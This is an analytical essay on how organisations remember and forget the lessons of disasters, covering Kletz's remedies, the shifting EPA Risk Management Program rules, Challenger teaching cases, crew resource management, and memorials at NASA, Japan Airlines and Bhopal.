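Federal rules are also hard to repeal. An agency has to publish a proposal, take comments and defend its decision in court. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal to loosen the Risk Management Program, cites Supreme Court decisions that require an agency to acknowledge a change of policy and give good reasons for it, but not to prove that the new policy is better. A company's own standard doesn't have these protections, and a single manager may be able to drop it.

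People forget the reasons for rules because the reasons are usually recorded apart from the rules. A federal agency explains a new rule in a long preamble in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, but the Code of Federal Regulations, which engineers and inspectors consult, contains only the rule. The history of the program in the EPA's proposal starts with the laws and standards of the 1990s and does not mention Bhopal. It is a legal history, so the omission doesn't prove that the agency has forgotten the disaster. But a reader who learned about the program from the proposal would know what each requirement costs without knowing which disaster led Congress to act.

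People who don't know the reason for a rule can see the burden it imposes but not what it prevents. At Bhopal, turning off the refrigeration saved money every day, while the benefit of keeping it on would appear only if something contaminated the tank.

### Kletz's four remedies

Kletz's first remedy was to put a note beside every rule, explaining it and describing accidents it would have prevented. Such a note would at least have told the designers who enclosed ICI's compressor house in 1968 what they were giving up.

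The EPA's experience suggests that such notes should stay outside the legal text. Its rules had long required plants to consider "siting", meaning where they put their equipment. In 2024 the agency added a phrase to explain that this included the position of buildings, hazards from neighboring plants and the distance to the public. The EPA now says it meant only to clarify the requirement, but that companies may think they must analyze each item separately.

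Kletz also wanted companies to keep discussing old accidents in training and safety meetings, and to check regularly that people were still following the recommendations. American rules only partly support this. A plant must keep its hazard analyses for as long as the process runs, but it may discard an accident investigation report after five years. The accidents Kletz described recurred after ten years or more, so a plant could legally discard a report before it was needed.

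His third remedy was never to remove equipment or abandon a procedure without first finding out why it was there. OSHA's standard has a similar requirement, called management of change. Before altering a process, a company must write down the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety. Engineers had learned the need for this from Flixborough in England, where a temporary pipe failed in 1974 and the explosion killed 28 people. Such a review would have forced managers at Bhopal to say what would keep the MIC cool once the refrigeration was off, though they might still have approved the shutdown. The procedure is also poor at catching gradual deterioration, such as corrosion, because a review starts only when someone proposes a change. The EPA requires management of change in Program 3, its strictest level, but not in Program 2, which is mainly for simpler processes at smaller businesses.

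The last remedy was to design the hazard out. Kletz summed it up in the title of a 1978 article, "What you don't have, can't leak". Engineers call this inherently safer design, and there are four ways to do it: use less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the process. MIC was an intermediate, which the plant made and then turned into something else, and Kletz pointed out that storing it was convenient but not essential. Leaving out the storage tank depends less on memory than installing a scrubber, because managers can switch a scrubber off, but a successor who doesn't know why there is no tank can still build one.

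DuPont applied this idea at its plant in La Porte, Texas, by using MIC almost as soon as it was made, so that little could escape at once. This removed most of the MIC hazard but not the others in the same insecticide unit, where a leak of another toxic chemical, methyl mercaptan, killed four workers in 2014. The plant at Institute kept storing MIC on a large scale for more than two decades after Bhopal. An explosion there in 2008 killed two workers and threw debris close to an MIC tank. Bayer, which owned the plant by then, cut its stock of MIC and stopped making it in 2011, partly because regulators were phasing out one of the pesticides made with it.

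### The American rule since 2017

The EPA's Risk Management Program covers about 11,500 facilities that hold large amounts of listed toxic or flammable chemicals. Each facility must assess how a worst-case release could affect its surroundings, review its past accidents and send the EPA a risk management plan. Facilities in Programs 2 and 3 also need a prevention program.

In April 2013 fertilizer exploded in the town of West, Texas, killing 15 people, and that August President Obama ordered agencies to improve chemical safety. The EPA issued stricter rules in January 2017, a week before he left office. Since then the rules have changed with the presidency. National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026) counts the latest proposal as the fourth in ten years.

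| Requirement | 2017 | 2019 | 2024 | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study safer technology | Paper, petroleum and chemical plants | Dropped | Petroleum and chemical plants; some must also adopt a safer measure | New Program 3 processes only, in any industry |
| Hire outside auditors | In some circumstances | Dropped | After one accident | Drop, or require only after two accidents in five years |
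| Find the root cause of accidents | Yes | Dropped | Yes | No change |
| Tell the EPA why the plant declined certain safety recommendations | No | No | Yes | Drop |

Few of these requirements have ever applied to anyone. Most of the 2017 rule had compliance dates in 2021 or 2022, but the EPA repealed those parts before then. According to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026), plants have until May 10, 2027, to comply with the main parts of the 2024 rule. Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026), published in August, forecast a final version of the new rule by the end of the year. None seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2024 rule remains the law. Opponents have challenged each version in court, and Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) reports that most of the cases are pending but dormant.

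The EPA argues that the older program was already working. Reported accidents fell from 147 in 2014 to 81 in 2023, or from about 12 to 7 per 1,000 facilities. The 2024 rule came too late to have caused that decline. The agency expects its changes to save companies about $235 million to $240 million a year, mostly because fewer existing plants would have to adopt safer technology. The agency would concentrate on plants that have accidents, and could still require safer technology from them through enforcement. *Drummond praises EPA proposal to roll back Biden-era rule* (Bennett-Steele, 2026) reports that Oklahoma's attorney general, Gentner Drummond, called the 2024 changes "an egregious overreach", while Emma Cheuse, a lawyer at the environmental group Earthjustice, accused the EPA of "going backward on safety".

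The accident figures can support either side. The EPA notes that most accidents with offsite effects happened at facilities outside the group with the strictest requirements. From 2014 to 2023, that group had 91 of the 335 such accidents, or 27%, but it contained only 662 facilities, about 6% of the total. Its share of accidents is high partly because the EPA put petroleum and chemical plants into the group if they had recently had an accident.

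The cost-benefit calculation has a similar weakness. Accidents at these facilities cost an average of $278 million a year, and the safer-technology requirements would cost them $209 million a year. The requirements would have to prevent 75% of the damage to pay for themselves, and the EPA knows of no data suggesting that they would prevent even half. This is a strong objection if the next decades resemble the last one. But the estimate leaves out some kinds of damage and covers only ten years, which is a short time in which to observe a catastrophe. If, to use invented figures, an accident at one of these plants caused $10 billion of harm once every 50 years on average, expected losses would rise by $200 million a year, and the requirements would need to prevent 44% of the new total. That is still a lot to expect, but a ten-year record would have an 82% chance of containing no such accident.

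Better data may not be available. In 2019 the EPA justified its repeal partly by finding that places with similar rules did not have lower accident rates. In 2022 it looked again at New Jersey, which has required such studies for years, and decided that zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries were too few to support a conclusion. The second analysis was more careful, but it left the agency relying on case studies and engineering judgment. Requiring proof that a rule reduces accidents will therefore count against any rule aimed at very rare accidents.

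The EPA also says that owners are "in the best position" to choose safer technology. They do know their plants better than a regulator does, and a forced change can introduce unexpected hazards. But the owner pays for the change, while much of the benefit goes to the neighbors. Refineries that use hydrogen fluoride, which the agency says is lethal at 30 parts per million, could switch to other methods at an estimated cost of $50 million to $900 million. An owner's knowledge is also no guarantee of safety, since Union Carbide India knew its Bhopal plant better than the people living nearby did, and this did not prevent the disaster there.

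This dispute is not a clear case of forgetting, because the EPA discusses the reasons for the 2024 rule at length but gives them less weight, and most of the disputed requirements never took effect, so plants had not yet acted on them. If the proposal becomes final, the 1996 program, which carries lessons from the 1980s, would largely survive. But existing plants would mostly have to study safer technology only after something had gone wrong at their own site, which would make it harder to learn from accidents elsewhere.

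### When the hazard changes and the rule does not

Critics say that safety rules preserve a lesson in the form it took just after an accident, and that costs keep growing as rules accumulate. The Risk Management Program supports the first complaint. The EPA drew up the program's list of chemicals in 1994, mainly by how toxic or flammable they were. In 2002 the Chemical Safety Board examined 167 serious accidents involving dangerous reactions and found that more than half involved chemicals outside the OSHA and EPA rules. Ammonium nitrate, the fertilizer that exploded in West, was not on the EPA's list, and the 2017 rule did not add it. Because the list was too narrow in these cases, the remedy was to update the rule rather than repeal it.

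Regulators can keep a rule from going out of date by stating its aim and letting each plant choose how to meet it. The EPA has proposed returning to this approach for backup power. The 2024 rule required backup power for equipment that detects leaks, while the proposal would let owners decide whether they need it. Plants could then adapt as their equipment changes, but inspectors would find it much harder to judge an owner's decision than to check for a generator.

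Another way is to give a rule an end date. Under one of the EPA's options, the requirement for outside audits would expire after ten years. This forces a review, but the rule lapses if nobody is paying attention, and by then those who remember the accident may be leaving. Setting a review date instead, and keeping the rule in force until somebody decides otherwise, would avoid that.

The reviewers would still need to know what to look for, and they could learn this from Kletz's note if it named the hazard as well as the accident. ICI could safely have enclosed its compressor houses once the compressors no longer handled flammable gas.

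## Does teaching disasters as cases change decisions?

Engineers can learn what a rule is for from the kind of note Kletz wanted beside each one, but they get no practice at making decisions that no rule covers. Teachers use past disasters to provide that practice. Business and engineering students debate the decision to launch Challenger, airline crews study crashes, and NASA has shown its staff the wreckage of Columbia.

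### The launch disguised as a car race

In the best-known version of the Challenger case, students don't know they are deciding about a spacecraft. Two management scholars wrote it in the 1980s as *Carter Racing* and have since renamed it *Speed Ventures* (Brittain and Sitkin, 2021). The student plays BJ James, co-owner of a struggling racing team, who has an hour to decide whether to enter a televised race. The team's engine has failed in 7 of the season's 24 races. The engine mechanic suspects cold weather, and it is 40°F, 13 degrees colder than at any earlier race. But the chief mechanic has plotted the failures against temperature and sees no connection.

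The chart in the Carter Racing case leaves out the 17 races in which nothing broke. Its numbers come from the space shuttle, which had damage at the booster's segment joints on 7 of its 24 flights before the Challenger disaster. The link between cold and damage appeared only when the Rogers Commission added the undamaged flights, so students have to notice the gap and ask for the rest of the data. Teachers commonly report that most groups vote to race, but these are classroom impressions, not results from a controlled study. A former student recalled in an online post, *Carter Racing Exercise?*, that the class learned about the connection to Challenger only after deciding.

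Hiding the outcome of a case protects students from hindsight bias, because a student who opens a case called "Challenger" already knows which answer is right. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how an event had turned out thought the outcome was more predictable than people who didn't know did.

But voting to race is more reasonable than it looks afterward. Finishing in the top five, which the team has done in half its races, could win it a tire sponsorship worth $1 million a year. Another blown engine would cost it a $500,000 oil contract. If we count one year of each contract and ignore smaller sums, racing is worth about $854,000 on average and withdrawing is worth $500,000. Racing is the better bet unless the chance of engine failure is above about 59%, roughly twice the season's average of 29%. The full data suggest a much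 higher risk in the cold, but a student who hasn't seen them can sensibly choose to race and then be told that the same choice killed seven astronauts, even though NASA's managers were risking lives as well as money.

The disguise also changes who gives the warning and what evidence he has. In the second part of the case, Brittain and Sitkin's worried mechanic left school at sixteen, admits he has only a theory, and can't explain a failure at 75°F. Thiokol's engineers faced a similar counterexample, but they had laboratory tests showing that cold rings were slow to spring back, and their company had at first supported them. The exercise gives students good practice in looking for missing data, but less practice in holding to a recommendation when an important customer objects.

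Other teachers use the same figures. In *A Challenging Case of Data Analysis*, Franklin takes the data from the Rogers Commission's report, removes the trial numbers, and asks students to judge a character who showed only the points with the most incidents.

### Would a better chart have stopped the launch?

Edward Tufte, a writer on the design of charts, argued in *Visual Explanations* (1997) that Thiokol's engineers had failed to present their own evidence. They had prepared 13 charts for the telephone conference, but none plotted damage against temperature for all the flights. Tufte drew that chart himself. With the right chart, he wrote, "no one would have dared to risk the Challenger in such cold weather."

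Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002) replied that the engineers could not have drawn it. Roger Boisjoly was one of those engineers, so he was defending his own conduct, but several of the paper's objections are about facts that others can check:

- The engineers had calculated O-ring temperatures for only two shuttle flights, 53°F and 75°F. In September 1985 Boisjoly had listed launch temperatures among the data they needed, and they received none of it.
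- Tufte mixed the temperature of the rings with that of the air. On the cold flight of January 1985, the air was at 64°F at launch but the rings were at 53°F.
- Tufte scored every kind of damage together, while the engineers were most worried about gas getting past a ring that had not sealed. On the cold flight the gas left black grease around 80 degrees of one joint's circumference and 110 degrees of another's. On the 75°F flight it left a light gray trace around 30 to 40 degrees.

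The managers saw the warm flight as evidence against a temperature effect, but the engineers thought it showed that the seals were unreliable in any weather and got worse in the cold. The engineers would have preferred to stop all launches until they had found the cause, but NASA had decided in August to keep flying during the redesign. So they argued only against launching at temperatures outside their flight experience.

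Tufte was right that the undamaged flights mattered. Robison and colleagues concede that two flights are weak evidence of a correlation and that the presentation could have been better. Tufte's claim about what the chart would have achieved is much harder to defend. A manager who wanted to launch could still have pointed to four test motors that had fired on the ground with rings at 47°F to 50°F without leaking. Thiokol also had money at stake. KIOS's *40 years after Challenger* (2026) reports that the company faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed a launch, and that its $800 million contract was due for renewal in 1986.

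The simpler story, that a better chart would have stopped the Challenger launch, has spread anyway. The design writer Tog, in *From Tog on Software Design*, says that Tufte's slide "would have saved the astronauts". A student who learns this version will try to draw better charts, which is useful, but may miss the argument over whether the engineers should have had to prove the launch unsafe. Brian Russell, one of the Thiokol staff on the pre-launch call, told KIOS that "it's impossible to prove that it's unsafe". He and his colleagues could show only that the risk was rising.

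The reply to Tufte grew out of a class on Challenger at the Rochester Institute of Technology, which two of its authors had taken as first-year engineering students. Checking a famous case against the record may teach more than being told its lesson, though it takes far longer than an afternoon's exercise.

### Tenerife and the training of crews

Airlines can use cases more systematically than universities because their pilots have to return regularly for training. The crash they discuss most often is the 1977 collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people.

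A bomb at another airport in the Canary Islands had diverted flights to Tenerife, where parked airplanes blocked part of the taxiway. Two Boeing 747s, one from KLM and one from Pan Am, therefore had to taxi along the runway. In the fog, the crews could not see each other's airplanes, and the controllers could not see either one. When the KLM captain began to open the throttles, his first officer reminded him they had no clearance. The controller then read out the route to fly after takeoff, which was not permission to take off. While the first officer was repeating it back, the captain started the takeoff.

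The first officer finished by saying they were "now at takeoff". The controller thought he meant they were waiting in position, answered "OK" and told them to stand by. At that moment the Pan Am crew radioed that they were still on the runway. The two transmissions overlapped, and the KLM crew heard mostly a squeal. Their flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am airplane was clear of the runway. The captain, one of KLM's most senior instructors, said it was, and neither of his colleagues challenged him again.

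Aviation authorities responded to the wording problem by reserving "takeoff" for giving or cancelling permission to take off. Getting junior officers to challenge a captain was harder. In December 1978 a United Airlines crew in Portland, Oregon, worked on a landing-gear problem until the fuel ran out, and ten people died. The NTSB asked the FAA to have airlines train captains to involve their crews and train other crew members to be more assertive. NASA held a workshop on the subject in 1979, and United began a full program in 1981. This training became known as crew resource management (CRM), and the FAA later made it compulsory for American airlines.

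A typical course begins in a classroom, where crews discuss accidents like these and practice ways of raising a concern. They then fly a complete trip in a simulator while the instructor introduces faults, and afterward review how they shared the work. The US Navy and Marine Corps require ground training and an evaluation in flight or in a simulator every year. Repetition matters because attitudes fade. A 1991 study found that civilian pilots lost enthusiasm for the ideas over time, and a 1999 paper reported some decline in attitudes even with repeated courses.

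Tenerife is also easy to reduce to a story about an arrogant captain. Dutch investigators objected at the time that the Spanish report put too much blame on the KLM crew and too little on the confusing radio exchange. *Driven to Distraction*, a study of American gas pipeline operators from 2002 to 2012, suggests that such a narrow lesson could draw attention away from other causes. After failures that companies attributed to human error, they had fewer failures of that kind but more from other causes. The finding is a correlation in another industry, but an instructor could guard against the same effect by spending as much time on the blocked radio call as on the captain.

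### What the evidence on training covers

Researchers usually sort evaluations of training into four levels developed by the American researcher Donald Kirkpatrick: whether people liked the training, what they learned, whether they behave differently, and whether the organization gets better results. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues) combined 16 evaluations. *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme* (O'Connor, Jones and colleagues, 2012) then examined the Navy's training.

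| Level | 16 combined evaluations | US Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Reactions | Average rating of 4 out of 5 | Average rating of 4.1 out of 5 in 51,570 survey responses |
| Learning | Large effect on attitudes, medium effect on knowledge | Positive attitudes among 553 aviators; generally good scores on 172 knowledge tests |
| Behavior | Large effect | Not measured |
| Results | Not measured | No evidence of an effect on the accident rate, 1997–2007 |

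Evidence on reactions is the most plentiful but the least informative about safety. In the Navy survey, 83% of responses indicated that the training was helping. But 85.3% of responses across all the survey's questions were just as positive, so the aviators may simply have been inclined to agree. Airlines also tended to evaluate nothing beyond reactions. A University of Aberdeen survey presented at the CAA (2001), Britain's aviation regulator, found that 60% of companies evaluated reactions, mostly through informal feedback, while 36% checked knowledge and 21% checked attitudes.

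Behavior in a simulator is a better test, because an observer can record whether the first officer speaks up when the captain makes a mistake. Earlier Navy studies found that crews coordinated better after training, but the studies were small, averaging about 49 participants, and tested people immediately after the course. Crews in a simulator also know that an observer is assessing them, so the results show that they can speak up, but not that they will on an ordinary flight two years later.

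Studies have reached different conclusions about whether the training reduces accidents. A 1991 paper reported fewer naval accidents caused by aircrew error, but a 1999 paper found no effect. The Navy's flat accident rate from 1997 to 2007 doesn't prove that the training failed. The training began in the late 1980s and every aviator received it, so O'Connor and colleagues had no untrained group for comparison.

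Even a good study might miss a real benefit. Suppose a fleet has ten accidents a year from crew error, and training prevents a fifth of them. The fleet would have about 100 such accidents in the ten years before the training began and 80 in the ten years after. Because of chance variation, a standard test would detect this difference only about one time in three. *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006), a review of 28 published accounts, concluded that the training's true impact was still unknown. The case for keeping it rests mainly on changes in behavior and on the many crashes in which somebody knew of the danger but didn't press the point.

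Evidence on ethics teaching is thinner. In 2009 the psychologist Alison Antes and colleagues combined 26 evaluations of ethics courses for scientists and found a modest overall benefit. Interactive courses built around cases did better than others, though they may also have had keener teachers. These findings don't show that an engineer who studied Challenger is more likely to delay a launch. A school could get closer to an answer by teaching the Carter Racing case to a randomly chosen half of its students. Some months later, it could give all of them a problem from another field that leaves out the cases where nothing went wrong, and count how many in each group ask for the missing cases.

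### Wreckage and veterans at NASA

The last shuttle flew in 2011, and many people with experience of the program retired or lost their jobs, so NASA could not rely on its staff's memory of the shuttle accidents for much longer. In January 2016 Michael Ciannilli, an engineer at the Kennedy Space Center who had helped run shuttle countdowns, started the Apollo, Challenger, Columbia Lessons Learned Program. He wanted to pass on what he called "tribal knowledge", including the reasons for doing things a certain way.

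The program brought witnesses and newcomers together. NASA's *Lessons Learned Program Covers Past, Focuses on the Future* describes an event marking fifty years since the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967. Two speakers had been at their consoles during the fire. Ciannilli also led tours of a room in Kennedy's Vehicle Assembly Building that held about 84,000 pieces of Columbia, and lent some pieces to researchers. Visitors included interns, company executives and representatives of NASCAR, the stock-car racing organization. Ciannilli later took some of the debris around the country. NASA's *The Mission Continues* describes the stop at the Marshall center, where displays and panel discussions were meant for both veterans and engineers early in their careers.

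NASA had sealed Challenger's wreckage in old missile silos, so showing wreckage to staff, as Japan Airlines also does, was a change for the agency. Michael Leinbach, a retired launch director, said on NASA's podcast *Rocket Ranch* (2018) that burying it had been "not the right decision". He thought the agency's leaders had wanted to put the accident behind them because nearly all American launches were about to depend on the shuttle.

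Witnesses can explain such pressures better than a technical report can, but they also make mistakes. In the same interview, Leinbach recalled that the engineers who argued against launching Challenger worked for Marshall. They worked for Thiokol, and Marshall's managers disputed their recommendation to delay. Leinbach, then a young engineer in Florida, had not taken part in the call. A listener who knew only his account would misunderstand the relationship between customer and contractor, which is central to the case, so testimony works best alongside the documents.

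NASA's published evidence for the program covers only people's reactions to it. Ciannilli said visitors often left the debris room "a little different than when they arrived". That may well be true, but nobody has reported whether they later made different decisions.

collectSPACE's *Columbia Learning Center to expand access to shuttle tragedy debris* (2025) reports that NASA had made the program part of a wider one to prevent accidents and ended the tours. Most of the debris would stay in storage. NASA planned to open a learning center elsewhere at Kennedy in January 2026, with a film, some of the debris, and multimedia stations about the accidents. Any badged employee at Kennedy could visit on any day, while the old room required an arranged tour. But if visits are voluntary, the people most confident they have nothing to learn may never go, as with NASA's lesson library.

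The center still seemed unfinished on February 25, 2026, when more than 400 people at the Johnson Space Center in Houston came to hear about Columbia and see some of the debris. The event's archive entry, Thurston and Erickson (2026), in *NASA Talks*, describes David Erickson, an accident specialist, as helping to develop the center. The other speaker, Scott Thurston, was the retired manager who had been responsible for Columbia. NASA filmed the event, and the archive includes a 32-minute video of Erickson's talk. New employees can watch it after the last witnesses have gone, but they won't be able to ask questions.

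## Do anniversaries and memorials keep lessons alive?

People hold anniversaries and build memorials mainly to honor the dead, but organizations also hope they will teach newcomers what went wrong. Each practice needs judging on both counts, because a ceremony can comfort a family without teaching engineers why a seal failed, and a lecture on the seal can leave out the people who died.

### NASA's Day of Remembrance

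In January 2004, shortly before the first anniversary of the Columbia accident, NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, set aside the last Thursday of every January as a Day of Remembrance. It honors the 17 astronauts who died in Apollo 1, Challenger and Columbia. All three accidents happened between January 27 and February 1, so one day can commemorate all three. Fox News reported that O'Keefe said the astronauts had died "because we failed" and told staff to keep the consequences of failure in mind every day of the year. At Kennedy Space Center, staff observed a minute of silence and later dedicated the room where NASA would keep Columbia's wreckage.

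NASA now holds its Day of Remembrance on the fourth Thursday of January, which in 2026 fell on January 22, six days before the fortieth anniversary of the Challenger disaster. *Not for Glory, but for the Progress of Discovery* (Hymel, 2026) describes the ceremony at Arlington National Cemetery, where NASA administrator Jared Isaacman laid wreaths at the memorials to the Apollo 1, Challenger and Columbia crews. The remarks quoted in the article are mainly about courage and discovery. Isaacman also said that the Apollo 1 astronauts' deaths had strengthened safety, but none of the quoted remarks is about O-rings or the argument on the night before Challenger's launch.

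Families of all three crews came to the ceremony at Kennedy, according to BNT News, a Bulgarian outlet relaying the Associated Press. The center's deputy director, Kelvin Manning, told them that the lessons required constant vigilance, now more than ever, because rockets were launching almost daily and astronauts would leave for the Moon within weeks. Goldman and Good (2026) report in *NASA Pays Respect to Astronauts Who Lost Their Lives* that the program also included music, a bell and a moment of silence. At least five other NASA centers held events.

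NASA staff discuss safety as well as attending ceremonies. In one recent year, the agency's leaders held an online safety meeting for all employees. At the Glenn center in Ohio, the deputy director, Dawn Schaible, talked about her work on recovering Columbia's payload and warned staff against complacency. She asked them to pause, listen and ask questions during their ordinary work. In 2023 Bob Cabana said the day was for honoring the dead but "more importantly, it's so we do not forget the hard lessons", as SpacePolicyOnline reported. He also asked staff to make sure people could raise concerns without fear of retribution.

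The day succeeds as a tribute, since relatives still travel to it after forty years. It teaches general advice about speaking up and listening, but little about how either shuttle failed. That may suit an agency that no longer flies shuttles, but the engineers who worried about Columbia's wing did speak up, and asked three times for pictures. The managers above them needed the advice most. Wayne Hale, a former shuttle program manager, told SpacePolicyOnline in 2023 that leaders and supervisors should listen carefully and encourage their workers to raise concerns. One day a year is little time to teach that, especially since the pressure to keep to schedule and budget never goes away, as Hale told a NASA advisory group the same month.

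### Flight 123 and the Safety Promotion Center

Japan Airlines (JAL) has built much more of its staff training around a single crash, the loss of flight 123 in 1985. The cause was a faulty repair that nobody could see from the cabin. In 1978, after the airplane's tail struck a runway, a Boeing team repaired the rear pressure bulkhead, the wall that holds in the cabin air. The team was supposed to put one continuous strip of metal across a joint but used two separate pieces. This left a single row of rivets carrying a load meant for two, and the metal cracked a little more with each flight.

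JAL opened its Safety Promotion Center at Haneda airport in Tokyo on April 24, 2006, more than 20 years after the crash. The airline had suffered a series of serious incidents in 2005 and called in five outside experts. Ionides reports in FlightGlobal that they recommended the center. JAL's description, reproduced by the International Federation of Airworthiness, lists exhibits including the broken bulkhead, part of the rear fuselage, the cockpit voice recorder, photographs of the crash site and the passengers' belongings.

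JAL uses the building to train its own staff, though many outsiders visit too. MLIT, Japan's transport ministry, describes the main audience as employees who joined after the crash, then about 95% of the total. By the time Arab News carried a report from the Jiji news agency, fewer than 4% of employees had been working for the airline in 1985, and over a third had not been born by then. Ordinary turnover alone could account for so few remaining. If the workforce had stayed the same size for four decades, it would have taken about 8% of staff leaving each year to reach that share.

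New employees also visit the crash site, a mountain ridge in Gunma prefecture, as part of their training. Arab News describes two of the center's guides. Yumiko Ito was working at a check-in counter at Haneda on the day of the crash, and suggested flight 123 to people who had missed other flights or arrived early, because it had empty seats. Rei Shinohara was 27 and in a second year at the company, but had already been to the site more than 30 times. Shinohara wondered whether the stories moved listeners. JAL is training young guides while Ito can still correct them, which prepares it for the loss of its witnesses better than a recorded talk could.

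The airline calls the center its "Fortress of Safety" and wants all its staff to remember that passengers have entrusted their lives to them. The center's manager told the Flight Safety Foundation that recruits knew flight 123 only as history, but after a visit they understood an accident "as a real thing". For most staff, that change in feeling may be the whole lesson, since a check-in agent doesn't need to know how a bulkhead is engineered. Mechanics need to learn more than that, because the repair team departed from the plan in a specific way that somebody could have caught by comparing the joint with the drawing.

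In *JAL Receives Richard Crane Award for Commitment to Safety*, Japan Airlines reports that the foundation gave it a safety award in 2024, partly for running the center. The award shows that people in the industry admire the center, but it doesn't measure what visitors do afterward.

Relatives of the victims have kept a separate tradition of climbing to the ridge. On August 12, 2026, the forty-first anniversary, 162 people from 49 families made the climb in heavy rain, according to *Memorial Climb to Osutaka Ridge* (Jiji Press, 2026). Kuniko Miyajima, 79, who lost her nine-year-old son, said that the climb got harder every year but that she wanted to build safety together with the airline. The airline could have made more use of relatives like her earlier. Machiko Taniguchi, whose husband died in the crash, first had a chance in July 2025, at 77, to speak directly to young staff responsible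 for flight safety, the International Federation of Airworthiness reports.

Every August from 2014 to 2025, JAL posted a message on Facebook mourning the victims and promising to fly safely. Kudo (2026), in *JAL's Memorial Message for the Crash Lapses on Facebook*, found no such message in 2026. JAL explained that it was reviewing how it used the page after 15 years, and said it was important to communicate about safety every day. Its president still attended the memorial service below the ridge that same evening, and the missing post is poor evidence of whether the airline is forgetting the crash or of what its mechanics know.

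### An evacuation and a drinking problem

On January 2, 2024, a JAL Airbus A350 landed at Haneda and hit a coast guard plane standing on the runway. The smaller plane was about to take relief supplies to victims of the previous day's earthquake. Controllers had told its crew to wait short of the runway, but the crew entered it, according to the Japan Transport Safety Board (2025). Five of the six people aboard the coast guard plane died, while all 379 people on the burning A350 got out.

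Harbison toured the Safety Promotion Center less than seven weeks before the Haneda evacuation, and his article, *Japan Airlines Embraces SAFETY FIRST (AND ALWAYS)*, describes the tour and then the evacuation. The connection between the two is uncertain, because the center teaches visitors about a crash in which an evacuation plan would have made no difference, and cabin crews everywhere practice evacuations. JTA's *A History of Reliability 58 Years of Safety and Assurance* describes a more direct link between an old accident and evacuation practice. JTA, an Okinawan airline in the JAL group, once had an airplane overrun a runway and burn, and since 2013 its ground staff have joined the crews in evacuation drills. If memory helped at Haneda, it may have done so through drills like these. Nobody can tell from one evacuation how much each influence contributed, or whether another airline's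 crew would have done as well.

Takahashi (2026), in *Drinking Scandals Follow One Another at JAL*, reports that the airline has had repeated alcohol cases despite an official recommendation to improve and a formal warning. It has tightened its rules after each scandal, with no visible effect, and its staff are increasingly discontented. If employees break safety rules after learning about 520 deaths, visiting the wreckage doesn't guarantee good conduct. But a few offenders are weak evidence of how thousands of their colleagues behave, and there might have been more offenders without the center. Stricter testing can also uncover cases that an airline would once have missed.

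JAL's accident record doesn't help in judging the center either. When the center opened in 2006, the airline had already gone two decades without a fatal accident, the last being flight 123, so the lack of fatal accidents since the opening can't be credited to the exhibits.

Before the 2024 collision at Haneda, a warning appeared on a controller's screen, but nobody acted on it. The Japan News editorial *Aircraft Collision at Haneda Airport* (2026) compares this with 2001, when two JAL airplanes nearly collided in the air despite an alert, and says the lesson was obviously not learned. But the two failures were different. The controller in 2001 noticed the alert but had no adequate procedure for responding, while the controllers in 2024 missed it, so a better procedure would not have been enough. The alert now includes a sound, which is harder to miss.

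### Two memorials at Bhopal

In Bhopal, where gas from a pesticide plant killed thousands in 1984, survivors and the state government disagree about what people should remember. On December 3, 2026, the forty-second anniversary, government offices in the city closed, ministers and the mayor paid tribute to the dead, and a library auditorium hosted a multi-faith prayer meeting. The New Indian Express' *42 years on, Bhopal gas tragedy survivors seek justice* (2026) reports that four survivors' organizations marched to the abandoned factory the same day and burned an effigy of Dow Chemical, which bought Union Carbide in 2001. They demanded long-term medical care, pensions and a cleanup of the pollution. The organizers said many more young people took part than in earlier years, according to EdexLive's *Bhopal gas tragedy 42nd anniversary*.

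Survivors have also built a museum. They started an informal memorial in the early 2000s, and a trust opened the Remember Bhopal Museum in 2014 but had to close it in 2022, after the pandemic. A new foundation reopened it with a temporary exhibition on December 2, 2026 (*'Remember Bhopal Museum' reopens on 42nd anniversary of Gas Tragedy*, 2026). In a darkened room, photographs of the dead hang alongside testimony from relatives and neighbors. Another exhibit is a model factory with the Bhopal plant on one side and Union Carbide's plant at Institute, West Virginia, on the other, so that visitors can compare the designs.

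The model is unusual because it teaches an engineering lesson to people who are not engineers. The museum also uses it to argue that the company accepted lower standards in India. The design differences are a fair subject, but a visitor could leave thinking that the American plant at Institute was safe. That plant also had serious accidents, and an exhibit on them would improve the lesson.

The state government has proposed a memorial of its own at the factory. Survivors' groups condemned the plan, which they said would be named "Neelkanth Bhopal" after the Hindu god Shiva, who in myth drank poison to save the world. They objected to giving a religious meaning to a company's negligence. They also feared that builders would pour concrete over buried waste before anyone had investigated it. The plan includes trees to clean the soil, but Balkrishna Namdeo, who leads one of the groups, said the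 roots would stop about 300 feet above many of the known contaminants. But the chief minister, Mohan Yadav, said the government would ask residents for suggestions and follow the courts' directions before deciding on a memorial or another use for the 87-acre site.

The government has completed one part of the cleanup. In January 2025 it moved 337 tonnes of hazardous waste from the factory to a disposal plant at Pithampur, which had burned it all by June, according to Prokerala's *Bhopal gas tragedy survivors hold torch march, demand justice* (2026). Yadav said that this was done scientifically, but survivors want the pollution regulator to publish what the burning released into the air, soil and water. Removing the stored waste also did not clean the ground, and the groups say that official scientific agencies have found contamination over at least 40 square kilometers. Rashida Bee, another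 of their leaders, accuses the government of using the memorial to divert attention from health care.

If the ground at Bhopal is contaminated, as survivors say, a concrete memorial would do practical harm by making it harder to take new samples. People there still disagree about how far the poison has spread. The NTSB accepted a smaller loss of evidence when it destroyed the wreckage of TWA 800, but it had already finished its investigation.

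### Stones and flood marks

Warnings carved in stone can last longer than museums, which depend on funding. Hundreds of stones, some centuries old, stand along Japan's northeastern coast. They mark where tsunamis reached or carry warnings to run for high ground. The best known is at Aneyoshi, a hamlet that tsunamis nearly wiped out in 1896 and 1933. After the 1933 wave, residents put up a stone carved with a warning not to build homes below it. Their descendants obeyed, and in March 2011 one of the highest waves ever measured in Japan stopped about 100 meters short of the stone, leaving the houses undamaged. In many other places, people had built below their stones, often in towns that needed flat land near the harbor or had put up seawalls.

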